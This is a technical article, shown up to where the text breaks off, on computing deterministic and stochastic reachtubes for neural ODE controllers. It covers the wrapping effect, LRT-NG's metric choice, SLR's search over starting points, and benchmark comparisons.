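# Computing and judging stochastic reachtubes for continuous-depth neural networks

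## The task: bounding every trajectory that starts in a ball

A continuous-depth neural network has an internal state that changes smoothly over time, following the solution of a differential equation, whereas an ordinary network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. The best-known continuous-depth model is the neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), in which a neural network computes the rate of change of the state. Engineers use such models to analyse time series and to control machines. If a machine can do damage, they want to know in advance which states it may enter, but they rarely know its starting state exactly. Reachability analysis therefore starts with a region of possible starting states and computes, for each of a series of later times, a region meant to contain every state the system can reach at that time. The sequence of these regions is called a reachtube.

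There are two broad ways to build a reachtube. Deterministic methods prove that each region of the tube contains every state that trajectories from the ball can reach at the corresponding time. Stochastic methods simulate a random sample of trajectories, estimate how far the others could deviate from them, and attach a confidence level to the result.

### One equation for the controller and the machine

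The state x follows dx/dt = f(x), where f is wholly or partly a neural network. The phrase "continuous depth" comes from a comparison with residual networks, whose layers each add a correction f(h) to the current state h. Euler's method with a time step of 1 performs the same update, h + f(h) (Neubauer, 2023, *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks*). Each solver step therefore corresponds to one layer, and smaller steps correspond to more layers that each make a smaller correction.

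A standard test case is the cart-pole, a cart on a track that has to move left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, trained a continuous-time recurrent network of eight neurons to do the balancing. Write s for the physical state (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity) and h for the activity of the eight neurons. The controller is then

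dh/dt = −h + tanh(Ws + Vh + b), F = 10 · tanh(Uh + c),

where F is the force on the cart and training sets the matrices W, V, U and the vectors b, c. The force changes the motion of the cart and pole, and this motion feeds back into the neurons. Neither half has a future of its own that one could analyse separately. Neubauer's definition of a neural control system therefore stacks the two into a single state x = (s, h) with a single equation. For the cart-pole it has 4 + 8 = 12 dimensions.

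The theory assumes that f is Lipschitz-continuous (its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input) and that no solution escapes to infinity in finite time. Every starting point then has exactly one trajectory, which continues indefinitely. The flow χ(t, x) is the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x.

The user chooses an initial ball B(x0, δ0), which holds all starting points within distance δ0 of a centre x0. In the cart-pole test, the centre has the pole at an angle of 0.001 and the other physical variables at zero. The initial radius is 0.0001, so the pole's starting angle varies only between 0.0009 and 0.0011. Because the ball spans all twelve dimensions, it also includes small disturbances to the neurons.

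The reachable set at time t is the set of states that trajectories from the initial ball occupy at that time, {χ(t, x) : x in B(x0, δ0)}. Because this set can have a complicated shape, a reachtube replaces it with a simple region Bj at each of a list of times t1, …, tk. Here Bj is usually a ball or an ellipsoid around the propagated centre χ(tj, x0). For the cart-pole, the times run to one second in steps of 0.00001 seconds, which gives 100,000 regions.

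Definitions differ on whether a reachtube must also cover the times between the listed ones. *Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2017) requires each region to contain every state that trajectories pass through from one listed time to the next, although its comparisons use a tube computed only at discrete times. The later stochastic methods define their tubes only at the discrete times. This difference hardly matters in practice when the steps are as fine as the cart-pole's, but with coarse steps a trajectory could enter and leave a dangerous region between two checks.

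### What a tube is for, and two ways it can fail

Most users want to show that the system avoids a set of unsafe states, such as pole angles from which the cart can't recover, so they check whether any region of the tube intersects that set. If the tube contains the reachable sets and doesn't intersect the unsafe set, no trajectory from the initial ball is in an unsafe state at the listed times.

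Others care less about a particular danger than about robustness, meaning how much a perturbation of size δ0 in the starting state can affect the state at time t. The tube's radius bounds the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed trajectories, which is why Neubauer treats robustness analysis as a special case of reachability analysis.

A tube that is too wide can touch unsafe states that no trajectory reaches, leading either user to reject a good controller. Neubauer illustrates this with the Dubins car, a simple model of a steered vehicle. The tube from LRT-NG, a deterministic tool, intersects a box of unsafe states, while the narrower tube from GoTube, a stochastic tool, passes beside it. She calls the LRT-NG result a false positive because the sampled trajectories stay out of the box. The samples alone don't establish this, since other trajectories from the same ball might enter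 the box. The GoTube result is better evidence, but it is only as reliable as GoTube's confidence level.

The opposite failure is a tube that misses some reachable states. This failure is more dangerous because the plot looks fine. The tube is narrow and stays clear of the unsafe set, so the user deploys the controller. Width alone is therefore a poor measure of a tube's quality, because leaving out reachable states can also make a tube narrower.

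### Why simulation alone is not enough

Simulating a few thousand trajectories instead of computing a tube can show that a controller is unsafe, if one of them enters the unsafe set (leaving aside errors in the numerical integration). If none does, the controller may still be unsafe, because the ball contains infinitely many starting points and a computer can try only finitely many. *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) notes that one can compute the solution from any chosen starting point but does not know what happens between the computed traces. The paper also calls exact prediction undecidable because these equations have no closed-form solution. That inference is loose, since the lack of a formula does not by itself make a question undecidable, but the limit on simulation holds regardless.

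A one-dimensional example shows how badly a sample of trajectories can underestimate the reachable set. Suppose dx/dt = x − x³ and the starting points fill the interval from −0.01 to 0.11. Trajectories that start above zero climb towards +1, and those that start below zero fall towards −1. If ten starting points are drawn at random, all ten lie above zero with probability (11/12)¹⁰, about 42%, because one twelfth of the interval lies below zero. In that case, all ten simulated trajectories are close to +1 by time 10, and the system appears to converge there from every starting point. The true reachable set at that time stretches nearly all the way from −1 to +1.

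More samples make this miss less likely, but no finite number makes it impossible. We could rule it out if we had a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate. Such a bound, called a Lipschitz constant of the flow, extends a statement about one sampled point to all the points around it. Both the deterministic and the stochastic methods below depend on such bounds, and they differ mainly in whether they prove or estimate them.

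### The wrapping effect

The most obvious alternative to sampling is to propagate the whole set of starting points at once. The solver begins with a box that encloses the set and computes with intervals instead of numbers, so each operation returns a range guaranteed to contain the true result, and each time step produces a new box. This method is sound, but in most cases of interest it is useless because the boxes grow much faster than the set they contain.

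Ramon Moore's classic example uses the equations x′ = y, y′ = −x, which rotate the plane. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) works through it with a square of side 0.1. The exact solution is the same square, rotated. If the algorithm can store only boxes with sides parallel to the axes, then after a rotation by 45 degrees it must use a box with sides √2 times as long to enclose the square. It then rotates that box instead of the square, and the same growth occurs at every step. After eight rotations, the true square is back where it started, still 0.1 wide, but the computed box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide, at 1.6, and has 256 times the area.

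Smaller steps don't help. A rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees multiplies the side by cos θ + sin θ. With sixteen steps per turn, each factor falls to about 1.31, but there are twice as many factors, and the box is about 72 times wider after one turn. As the steps shrink towards zero, the growth over one turn approaches e^(2π), roughly 535.

This is the wrapping effect, the growth of error when an algorithm encloses a set in a simple shape again at every step. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) notes that the enclosure can grow exponentially in the number of steps even when the exact set stays bounded and small. Wrapping a set once loses a little accuracy. The error grows because each enclosure becomes the starting set for the next step, so the algorithm propagates points that were never reachable and then encloses those as well.

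Rudolf Lohner's method reduces this growth by rotating the axes of the box along with the set. In Moore's example, this would remove the growth altogether. But a nonlinear flow also bends the set, and no choice of axes fits a bent set exactly, so some error remains and accumulates. On the neural cart-pole, Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues found that two established tools, CAPD (which uses Lohner's method) and Flow* (which represents sets with polynomials), could not extend a tube beyond 0.135 seconds.

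Some methods can prove a bound without wrapping. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) compares fifteen techniques in a table and lists four of the deterministic ones (LDFM, TIRA, Breach and PIRK) as free of wrapping. Wrapping comes from re-enclosing a propagated set, which these four avoid. The stochastic methods avoid it too, because they follow individual points from the initial ball to each time step, so the size of one region does not affect the next.

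### Three kinds of guarantee

People attach the word "guarantee" to tubes of very different strength. Three kinds come up in this field, and each answers a different question.

A deterministic overapproximation is a region proved to contain the whole reachable set:

χ(tj, x) lies in Bj for every x in B(x0, δ0).

No probability appears in it. If the proof and the software are correct, there are no exceptions.

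A containment guarantee at a confidence level makes the same claim about every starting point but allows some chance that the claim as a whole is false:

Pr[ χ(tj, x) lies in Bj for every x in B(x0, δ0) ] ≥ 1 − γ.

The probability is over the random samples the algorithm draws. With γ = 0.01, over many runs with fresh samples, at most about one tube in a hundred should miss a reachable state. Any single tube either contains the reachable set or doesn't, and if it doesn't, the formula doesn't limit how much it misses. Neubauer describes GoTube's result as a weaker assurance that the reachable states lie inside the tube with a probability such as 99%. The proofs determine whether the theorems guarantee this much, and whether the guarantee covers one time step or the whole tube.

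A probability-mass guarantee gives up the word "every". It requires a probability distribution over starting points and promises that most of them are fine:

Pr[ χ(tj, x) lies in Bj ] ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn at random from the initial ball.

When an algorithm establishes this from samples, it usually adds a confidence level, because an unlucky sample can make its result wrong here too.

The toy equation from earlier shows how the last two guarantees differ. Take the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 as the tube's region at time 10. If starting points are uniformly distributed, about 92% of trajectories end inside it, so it meets a probability-mass guarantee with ε = 0.1. But it does not enclose the reachable set, because it misses every trajectory that started below zero. The guarantee a user needs depends on how the starting point is chosen. If it varies at random in a known way and an occasional failure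 is tolerable, probability mass may be enough. If an adversary can pick the starting point, the user needs an enclosure, because the adversary can pick one of the 8% whose trajectories end outside the interval.

The algorithm listings for GoTube in the original papers label γ the "confidence level", but the procedure stops once it reaches a probability of 1 − γ. A user who sets γ to 0.99 to get 99% confidence is therefore requesting only 1%.

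The systems here are deterministic, so a cart-pole started twice from the same state follows the same path both times. Chance enters only when the algorithm picks which starting points to simulate, as Neubauer stresses. So γ does not cover gusts of wind, sensor noise or a pole heavier than the model assumes. Much of the earlier work on "stochastic reachability" concerns systems that are uncertain themselves, with unknown parameters or random jumps between modes of operation. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues say that GoTube is not yet suitable for systems with random dynamics, such as neural stochastic differential equations.

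### From LRT to GoTube

The stochastic methods grew out of a deterministic one, LRT (Lagrangian Reachtube), which Cyranka, Islam and colleagues introduced in 2017. LRT treats the initial ball as a body that the flow deforms, an idea from continuum mechanics, and multiplies the ball's radius by a proved bound on how much the flow stretches it. *Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to cover the states between time steps.

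LRT-NG followed in 2020, with tighter ellipsoids and several techniques to limit wrapping. In its developers' tests against LRT, CAPD and Flow*, it was the only tool to complete the two cart-pole benchmarks with neural controllers. The developers acknowledged that conservative methods still worked poorly for high-dimensional systems over long horizons, and named stochastic methods as future work.

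Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), published at the AAAI conference in 2021, took that direction. It finds the tube's radius by searching over starting points, combining random sampling with proved Lipschitz bounds. SLR was a theoretical framework without a public implementation. When Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues wrote their own, its running time exploded even on the low-dimensional Dubins car. In 2022 they published GoTube, which replaces the proved Lipschitz bounds with statistical estimates. Sophie Neubauer, who previously published as Sophie Gruenbacher, is the first author of the LRT-NG, SLR and GoTube papers, so the comparisons favouring each new method come from the people who built it.

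## Building a guaranteed tube by stretching the ball

LRT and its successor LRT-NG multiply the initial radius by a proved bound on how much the flow can stretch the ball. The difficult part is proving a bound that holds for every starting point and is still small enough to be useful.

### How the flow responds to a small change at the start

The deformation gradient F(t, x) = ∂χ(t, x)/∂x is the derivative of the flow with respect to the starting point. For the cart-pole with a neural controller, it is a 12 × 12 matrix. The entry in row i and column k is the rate at which the i-th state variable at time t changes with the k-th starting value.

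There is usually no formula for χ to differentiate, but F follows a differential equation of its own. Take the time derivative of F, swap the order of the two derivatives and apply the chain rule:

∂F/∂t = ∂/∂x (∂χ/∂t) = ∂/∂x f(χ(t, x)) = (∂f/∂x)(χ(t, x)) · F(t, x).

At time zero every point is still where it started, so χ(0, x) = x and F(0, x) is the identity matrix I. The result is the variational equation,

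dF/dt = (∂f/∂x) F, F(0) = I.

A solver can integrate it alongside the trajectory. For the cart-pole, this adds 144 scalar equations to the original twelve. The derivation needs more than the Lipschitz continuity assumed so far, since Gruenbacher and colleagues require f to be at least twice differentiable. Networks built from tanh meet this condition, but the derivation as it stands does not cover networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x) and so are not differentiable at zero.

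The equation dx/dt = x − x³, for which ∂f/∂x = 1 − 3x², shows how much F can vary between starting points. A trajectory that starts at 0 stays there, so dF/dt = F. F therefore grows as e^t, and nearby trajectories move away from 0. A trajectory that starts at 1 also stays put, but there dF/dt = −2F, so F shrinks as e^(−2t) and nearby trajectories converge to 1.

### From the derivative to an enclosure

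F describes infinitesimal changes, whereas the initial ball has a finite size. To bridge the gap, take any x in the ball and draw the straight line from x0 to x. The line stays inside the ball, and integrating the derivative along it gives the exact difference between the two trajectories:

χ(t, x) − χ(t, x0) = ∫₀¹ F(t, x0 + s(x − x0)) (x − x0) ds.

The norm ‖F‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. Suppose Λ is at least as large as ‖F(t, y)‖ for every y in the ball. Then the integrand is never longer than Λδ0, and

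‖χ(t, x) − χ(t, x0)‖ ≤ Λδ0.

This is the mean value inequality, and Λ is the stretching factor. The reachable set therefore lies inside a ball of radius Λδ0 around the propagated centre. Cyranka and colleagues compute the norm as the square root of the largest eigenvalue of FᵀF, a matrix used in continuum mechanics to measure the deformation of solid bodies.

The bound is certain, but it can be very loose, because Λ has to cover the most sensitive starting point in the ball. In the toy example, the starting points fill the interval from −0.01 to 0.11, so x0 = 0.05 and δ0 = 0.06. The stretching factor is largest at the point 0, where it reaches e^10, about 22,000, by time 10. The guaranteed radius is then about 1,320. No trajectory leaves the interval from −1 to +1, so the true maximum distance from the propagated centre is about 2. The guaranteed radius is more than 600 times that distance.

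### Choosing the shape of the region

In two or more dimensions, a Euclidean ball also wastes space because a flow usually stretches the initial ball in some directions and squeezes it in others. The enclosing ball has to be as wide in every direction as the reachable set is in its longest.

The Lagrangian methods therefore use a different norm at each time step. An invertible matrix A defines the norm ‖x‖_M = ‖Ax‖, where M = AᵀA is the metric. A ball in this norm is an ellipsoid in ordinary coordinates. If A0 defines the norm at the start and A the norm at time t, the stretching factor is the maximum of ‖A F A0⁻¹‖ over the initial ball. The mean value inequality holds in any metric, so a poor choice of A widens the tube but does not make it unsound.

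The linear flow with F = diag(2, 1/2) doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones. If the initial set is a disc of radius δ0, the true reachable set is an ellipse with semi-axes 2δ0 and δ0/2, whose area is πδ0², the same as the disc's. In the Euclidean norm the stretching factor is 2, so the enclosure is a disc of radius 2δ0 with an area of 4πδ0², four times that of the true set. If we instead choose A = F⁻¹ = diag(1/2, 2), the product AF is the identity and the stretching factor is 1. The enclosure is then the set of points with ‖Ax‖ ≤ δ0, which is exactly the true ellipse.

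LRT-NG uses this choice at every step. Gruenbacher and colleagues prove that, for a given gradient F, the metric that minimises the volume of the enclosing ellipsoid is M̂ = ÂᵀÂ with

Â = A0 F⁻¹.

The proof starts from the ellipsoid's volume, which in n dimensions is proportional to Λⁿ/det A (taking determinants as positive), where Λ = ‖A F A0⁻¹‖. The largest eigenvalue of a positive definite matrix is at least the geometric mean of all its eigenvalues, so Λⁿ ≥ det(A) det(F)/det(A0). The volume is therefore at least a constant times det(F)/det(A0) for any A. When A = Â, the product A F A0⁻¹ is the identity, so Λ = 1 and the ellipsoid attains this minimum.

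LRT had instead chosen its metric to minimise the stretching factor itself. It used the same metric at the start and at the end, so the best A was the one with the smallest ‖A F A⁻¹‖. The 2017 version found this A by numerical optimisation in more than two dimensions, and the 2018 version used an explicit formula. The LRT-NG paper calls the formula "a correct result for the wrong optimization problem". A small stretching factor doesn't imply a small region, because the region's volume also depends on the metric, which sets its shape. In the two-dimensional example, F has an eigenvalue of 2, so no metric can bring ‖A F A⁻¹‖ below 2, and the Euclidean metric already reaches 2. The disc is therefore optimal by LRT's criterion, although it has four times the necessary area.

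The theorem's metric is optimal for a single matrix F, and LRT-NG uses the gradient at the centre of the ball as F. The tube must also cover other starting points, which have different gradients. For example, if the two diagonal entries of F range over [1.8, 2.2] and [0.4, 0.6] across the ball, and Â = diag(1/2, 2), then the entries of ÂF range over [0.9, 1.1] and [0.8, 1.2]. The stretching factor is therefore 1.2, and the ellipse has semi-axes 2.4δ0 and 0.6δ0. A smaller ellipse, with semi-axes 2.2δ0 and 0.6δ0, would also be a proved enclosure. The theorem's metric is a very good choice when the gradients are similar throughout the ball, but it is not always the best one for the whole range of gradients.

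### One step of LRT-NG

The algorithm turns these formulas into a computer proof with interval arithmetic. [F] denotes a matrix of intervals that contains F(t, x) for every x in the initial ball, and [X] denotes a box around the current region of the tube. At the start, [F] is the identity and [X] is a box around the initial ball. Neubauer gives the method as a loop, which amounts to five operations per time step:

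1. Integrate the centre. A solver that bounds its own errors starts from the previous centre and returns a small box certain to contain the solution at the new time. The midpoint of the box becomes the new centre xj.
2. Integrate the variational equation in interval arithmetic. The derivative ∂f/∂x takes its range of values from the box [X], and the result is the new [F].
3. Choose the metric. The algorithm computes the gradient Fj at the centre and sets Âj = A0 Fj⁻¹.
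4. Bound the norm. It finds a number at least as large as ‖A F A0⁻¹‖ for every matrix F in [F], once with A = Âj and once in the Euclidean norm. Several published algorithms give such bounds for interval matrices, and the tool keeps the tightest.
5. Intersect. The two bounds give an ellipsoid and a Euclidean ball, both certain to contain every reachable state, so their intersection contains every reachable state as well. A box around the intersection becomes the new [X], and the loop returns to the first operation.

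The intersection helps because the ellipsoid can stick out of the ball even when its volume is much smaller. In the example with a range of gradients, the ellipse reaches 2.4δ0 to either side, while the Euclidean disc has a radius of 2.2δ0. Cutting off the two ends of the ellipse narrows the box [X] from 4.8δ0 to 4.4δ0. The next step uses [X] to compute [F], so even this small reduction benefits all later times.

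The first operation also needs some bookkeeping, because xj is only close to the true propagated centre. LRT carried the whole box around the centre from step to step, and the box grew through the wrapping effect. LRT-NG restarts from a point each time and adds the error to the radius:

σj = Λj−1,j σj−1 + εj, δj = Λ0,j δ0 + σj.

Here εj is the radius of the solver's new box, σj is the accumulated error of the centre, Λj−1,j is the stretching factor of the latest step in a small region around the centre, and Λ0,j is the stretching factor since time zero. The accumulated error starts at zero. It still grows in an unstable system because each step stretches the errors of all earlier steps, but the algorithm no longer adds the corners of a re-enclosed box.

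### Where the intervals come back in

The formula for δj always refers to the initial ball, and LRT-NG doesn't propagate the region from one step to the next. This doesn't fully prevent the wrapping effect, because [F] depends on earlier regions in two ways. First, the solver multiplies and re-encloses an interval matrix at every step, which produces wrapping in the space of matrices. LRT-NG reduces this with Lohner's rotation of the axes. Second, the solver evaluates ∂f/∂x over [X], so a wider region produces a wider range of derivatives, a wider [F], a larger stretching factor and then an even wider region.

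A one-dimensional example shows this feedback in isolation. Let dx/dt = −sin x, with the initial ball centred at 0. The centre stays at 0, and every trajectory that starts less than π away converges to it. The derivative of −sin x is −cos x. If the current region is the interval from −r to r, the interval version of the variational equation uses the largest value of −cos x on that interval. This value is −cos r until r reaches π, so the computed radius follows dr/dt = −r cos r up to that point.

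With δ0 = 1.5, slightly less than π/2, the derivative is negative throughout the region and the tube shrinks, as it should. With δ0 = 1.6, slightly more than π/2, the largest derivative is about +0.03. The tube widens a little and takes in points with larger derivatives, which make it widen faster. By time 10 its radius exceeds 7,000, although every trajectory is within 0.0001 of zero. With the exact stretching factor, the mean value inequality would give a radius of about 0.00015. The excess comes entirely from interval arithmetic, which applies the largest derivative in the region at every moment, even though no single trajectory has that derivative all the time.

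A user can sometimes avoid this by splitting the initial set into smaller pieces and computing a tube for each. Splitting takes little computation in one dimension, but halving every side of a twelve-dimensional box produces 4,096 pieces.

When a deterministic tool fails, the failure is usually visible. The volume of the regions grows by orders of magnitude in a short time, which the LRT-NG paper reports as a "volume blow-up". If the computation continues, the bounds can exceed the largest number the computer can store, and the output turns into infinities or undefined values. An earlier warning sign is the need for very small time steps. LRT-NG used steps of 0.01 on its two-dimensional benchmarks, but 0.00001 and 0.000001 on the two neural controllers. At the smallest of these, covering 0.35 seconds takes 350,000 steps. A blown-up tube is still a correct enclosure as long as its bounds are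 valid numbers, but it is too large to be useful as evidence of safety.

### LRT-NG against the other tools

Gruenbacher and colleagues compared LRT-NG with LRT, CAPD and Flow* on nine systems, measuring the average volume of the tube's regions over the time horizon. The table gives results for fourth-order integration where available. The quadcopter results are second-order, the neural ODE result is the same at first and second order, and the last row is first-order.

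| System (dimensions) | Horizon | Initial radius | LRT-NG | Flow* | CAPD | LRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator, a chemical reaction (2) | 9 | 0.01 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 40 | 0.01 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Dubins car (3) | 15 | 0.01 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.118 | 385 |
| Cardiac cell (2) | 10 | 0.0001 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
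| Robot arm (4) | 40 | 0.005 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | failed |
| Cart-pole, linear controller (4) | 10 | 0.0001 | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | failed |
| Quadcopter (17) | 2 | 0.005 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻³¹ | failed |
| Cart-pole, neural ODE controller (12) | 1 | 0.0001 | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | failed | failed | failed |
| Cart-pole, liquid time-constant controller (12) | 0.35 | 0.0001 | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | failed | failed | failed |

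Flow* has the smallest average volume on the first three systems, but only with fourth-order integration. At second order, its average volumes are far larger than LRT-NG's on all three. CAPD also has a smaller average volume than LRT-NG on the Dubins car.

The paper's text nevertheless calls LRT-NG superior on the Brusselator and the Van der Pol oscillator, based on plots that show the tubes late in the run. Both readings have some basis. On the Brusselator, Flow* is tighter on average up to time 9 but blows up before time 10, while CAPD lasts until 19.1 and LRT-NG until 22.6. Averaging only up to time 9 favours Flow* because it leaves out the blow-up.

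The ranking also changes with the size of the initial ball. On the cardiac-cell model with a radius of 0.0001, LRT-NG has the tightest tube. When the developers increased the radius to 0.001, LRT-NG blew up first, then CAPD, while Flow* stayed tight to the end of the run. The feedback through [X] would explain this, since a larger ball exposes the method to a wider range of derivatives from the start. Flow* keeps part of the dependence on the starting point in symbolic form, so it loses less information about which derivative belongs to which trajectory.

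Volumes in many dimensions also exaggerate differences in width. On the linearly controlled cart-pole, LRT-NG's average volume is about 3,600 times smaller than CAPD's. If that difference is spread evenly over the four dimensions, the widths differ by a factor of less than eight in each.

LRT-NG's strongest results are on the two neural controllers. One is a liquid time-constant network, a continuous-time network whose neurons respond at speeds that depend on their input. On this system Flow* blew up before 0.29 seconds with an average volume of 0.23, and CAPD before 0.33 seconds with 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. A twelve-dimensional ball with the same average volume would have a radius of about 0.86 for Flow*, about 0.03 for CAPD and 0.002 for LRT-NG. The LRT-NG radius is still twenty times the initial one. It is unclear how long LRT-NG ran, because the table and a figure caption give 0.35 seconds while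 the text gives 0.57.

For the neural ODE controller, the same conversion gives a radius of about 0.006 over one second, sixty times the initial radius. The volumes alone don't show how much of this growth is real spreading and how much is overestimation. Completing a benchmark means the tube stayed finite and fairly small. One second is also a short time to judge whether a controller can balance a pole.

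LRT-NG was moderately faster than Flow* on all the benchmarks, but CAPD, with its highly optimised interval arithmetic, was much faster than both.

### Deterministic tools since 2020

The claim that LRT-NG was the only deterministic tool that could handle neural controllers covered just the four tools in that comparison, and other tools soon reached longer horizons. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) introduced NNVODE, which propagates zonotopes (boxes sheared and extended in several directions) through nonlinear neural ODEs. On a controlled cart-pole with an initial radius of 0.0001, NNVODE took 835 seconds to compute a two-second horizon, while JuliaReach, an existing set-based tool, took 36. Flow* again failed, this time by exceeding the two-hour limit. These timings are a rough guide, because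 NNVODE's developers tried three to five parameter settings per tool and benchmark and concede that experts might get better results.

Higher-dimensional models were still hard to analyze. When Manzanas Lopez and colleagues added one and then two dimensions to a model of a damped oscillator, the computing time of their fastest method rose from 34 seconds to 146 and then 441. Their three other methods timed out on the largest model.

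More recent work balances tightness and computation differently. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, embed the network's dynamics in a larger system that preserves order, which yields guaranteed interval boxes with little computation. The boxes are looser than the sets that the tools CORA and NNV2.0 compute, and the paper demonstrates the method only on a spiral and a fixed-point attractor. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) instead encloses the network between two parallel linear functions, so the tube keeps a linear dependence on the starting point and only the remainder becomes an interval.

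## Turning the tube's radius into a search over starting points

In LRT-NG, any slack in the stretching factor widens the tube. Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR) takes its radius from simulated trajectories instead. It searches the initial ball for the starting point whose trajectory ends farthest from the propagated centre, and uses proved Lipschitz bounds only to determine when to stop searching.

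### The radius as a maximum

Let d(x) be the distance at time tj between the trajectory from x and the trajectory from the centre:

d(x) = ‖χ(tj, x) − χ(tj, x0)‖.

The region Bj is a ball around the propagated centre, so it contains the reachable set exactly when its radius δj is at least the true maximum,

m* = max d(x) over all x in B(x0, δ0).

Finding m* requires solving a new global optimisation problem at each time step. In the SLR paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues measure the distance in LRT-NG's volume-minimising metric, so Bj is an ellipsoid in ordinary coordinates.

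The function d can have many local maxima, so a search may settle on the wrong one. The largest distance found so far, the sample maximum m̄, cannot exceed the true maximum m*. SLR multiplies m̄ by a tightness factor μ and uses μm̄ as the radius. With μ = 1.1, this radius is at most 10% larger than necessary, though in twelve dimensions a 10% larger radius means about 3.1 times the volume. If m̄ is less than m*/μ, the tube misses some reachable states, and the rest of the algorithm is designed to make this unlikely.

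### The farthest trajectory starts on the surface

The search only needs to cover the surface of the ball, because the farthest trajectory starts there. Exactly one trajectory passes through each state, so running the equation backward from a final state recovers its starting point, and a small change in the final state changes the starting point only slightly. If y is inside the ball, every state close enough to χ(tj, y) therefore comes from a starting point that is also inside the ball. One of these states lies slightly beyond χ(tj, y) on the straight line away from the propagated centre, so the trajectory from y can't be the farthest.

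This map is a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous and has a continuous inverse. It sends the boundary of the initial ball to the boundary of the reachable set.

In one dimension, this solves the problem completely, because the surface of an interval is just its two endpoints. For dx/dt = x − x³ with starting points from −0.01 to 0.11, ten random samples could easily miss every trajectory that falls towards −1. Simulating the two endpoints is enough to find one, since the trajectory from −0.01 ends near −1, almost exactly 2 from the propagated centre. In two or more dimensions the surface has infinitely many points, so the search has to sample again, but over one dimension fewer.

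### Every time step starts from time zero

For each time tj, SLR discards its earlier samples and simulates new trajectories from the initial ball to tj, so enclosure errors can't accumulate from one region to the next. The steps are also independent, so they can run in parallel.

For dx/dt = −sin x with an initial radius of 1.6, simulating the two endpoints gives the correct radius at time 10, about 0.00009, whereas the interval calculation gave more than 7,000.

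Literally restarting every time takes a lot of computation. For a tube with 100,000 equally spaced regions, each starting point would need about 50,000 times as much integration as a single simulation of the whole horizon. Carrying the same trajectories forward from one time to the next would avoid this repetition without enclosing anything, because each trajectory is still a single point.

### One time step of the search

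The algorithm borrows an idea from tabu search, an optimisation method that marks areas it has already explored and stays out of them. Here the marked areas are caps, which are patches of the ball's surface. Gruenbacher and colleagues state the problem as minimising −d, while Neubauer restates it as maximising d, which is easier to follow. At each time tj, SLR repeats these operations:

1. Draw a starting point x uniformly at random from the surface of the initial ball.
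2. Integrate the trajectory from x to time tj, together with its deformation gradient F, and compute d(x).
3. If x lies outside all existing caps, climb from x to a local maximum of d by following the gradient, and add that maximum to the visited points. If x already lies in a cap, skip the climb.
4. Update the sample maximum m̄ if this produced a larger distance.
5. Draw a cap around each visited point x, consisting of all surface points within a straight-line distance of r(x) = (μm̄ − d(x))/λ. Here λ is a proved upper bound on the stretching factor. If m̄ has increased, recompute the older caps as well, since they are now larger.
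6. Compute the probability that at least one cap contains the farthest starting point. Stop when it reaches 1 − γ, and return the radius μm̄.

The climb needs to know how d changes as x moves along the surface. SLR describes surface points by n − 1 angles φ, and the chain rule gives

∂d/∂φ = uᵀ · F · ∂x/∂φ.

In the Euclidean metric, u is the unit vector from the propagated centre to the end of the sampled trajectory. The other two factors describe how the starting point moves with the angles and how the flow transmits that movement.

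The adjoint method, the usual way to train a neural ODE, computes gradients by solving a second equation backward in time. SLR needs no backward pass because it integrates F forward alongside the trajectory, and its developers claim that this halves the running time. That figure assumes that both passes take the same time. For the twelve-dimensional cart-pole, F adds 144 equations, whereas the adjoint method's backward pass integrates only the state and a twelve-entry vector. The speedup should therefore shrink as the dimension grows, and SLR may become slower than the adjoint method.

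The earlier linear flow, which doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, illustrates the effect of the climb. Let δ0 = 1, λ = 2 and μ = 1.1, and measure distances in the Euclidean metric. Suppose the first sample lies at 45 degrees, where d is about 1.46. Without a climb, this is also the sample maximum, and the cap around the sample has a radius of only 0.07. The climb leads to the right-hand end of the disc, where d = 2. This raises μm̄ to 2.2, and the cap at 45 degrees grows to a radius of 0.37. The cap around the new point has a radius of only 0.1, because caps shrink as the distance at their centre approaches its maximum.

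Anyone who implements SLR from the 2021 listing has to correct it in two places. The listing draws the angles φ without specifying a distribution, and drawing each angle uniformly does not distribute the points uniformly. On an ordinary sphere, a third of the points would fall within 30 degrees of a pole, although those two regions cover only 13% of the surface. A standard remedy is to draw n independent standard normal numbers and scale the vector they form to length δ0.

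The listing also returns the sample maximum m̄ as the radius, while the paper's text uses μm̄. The difference is serious because a tube of radius m̄ misses the farthest trajectory unless the search has found the exact maximum. Neubauer's 2023 listing returns μm̄ but samples from the whole ball. Her text restricts the problem to the surface, and the probability calculation relies on that restriction.

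### Why a cap is safe

A cap is useful because no point in it can have a distance above μm̄. Let y be any point in the cap around x. The triangle inequality limits the difference between their distances from the propagated centre to the distance between their trajectories, and the mean value inequality bounds this in turn:

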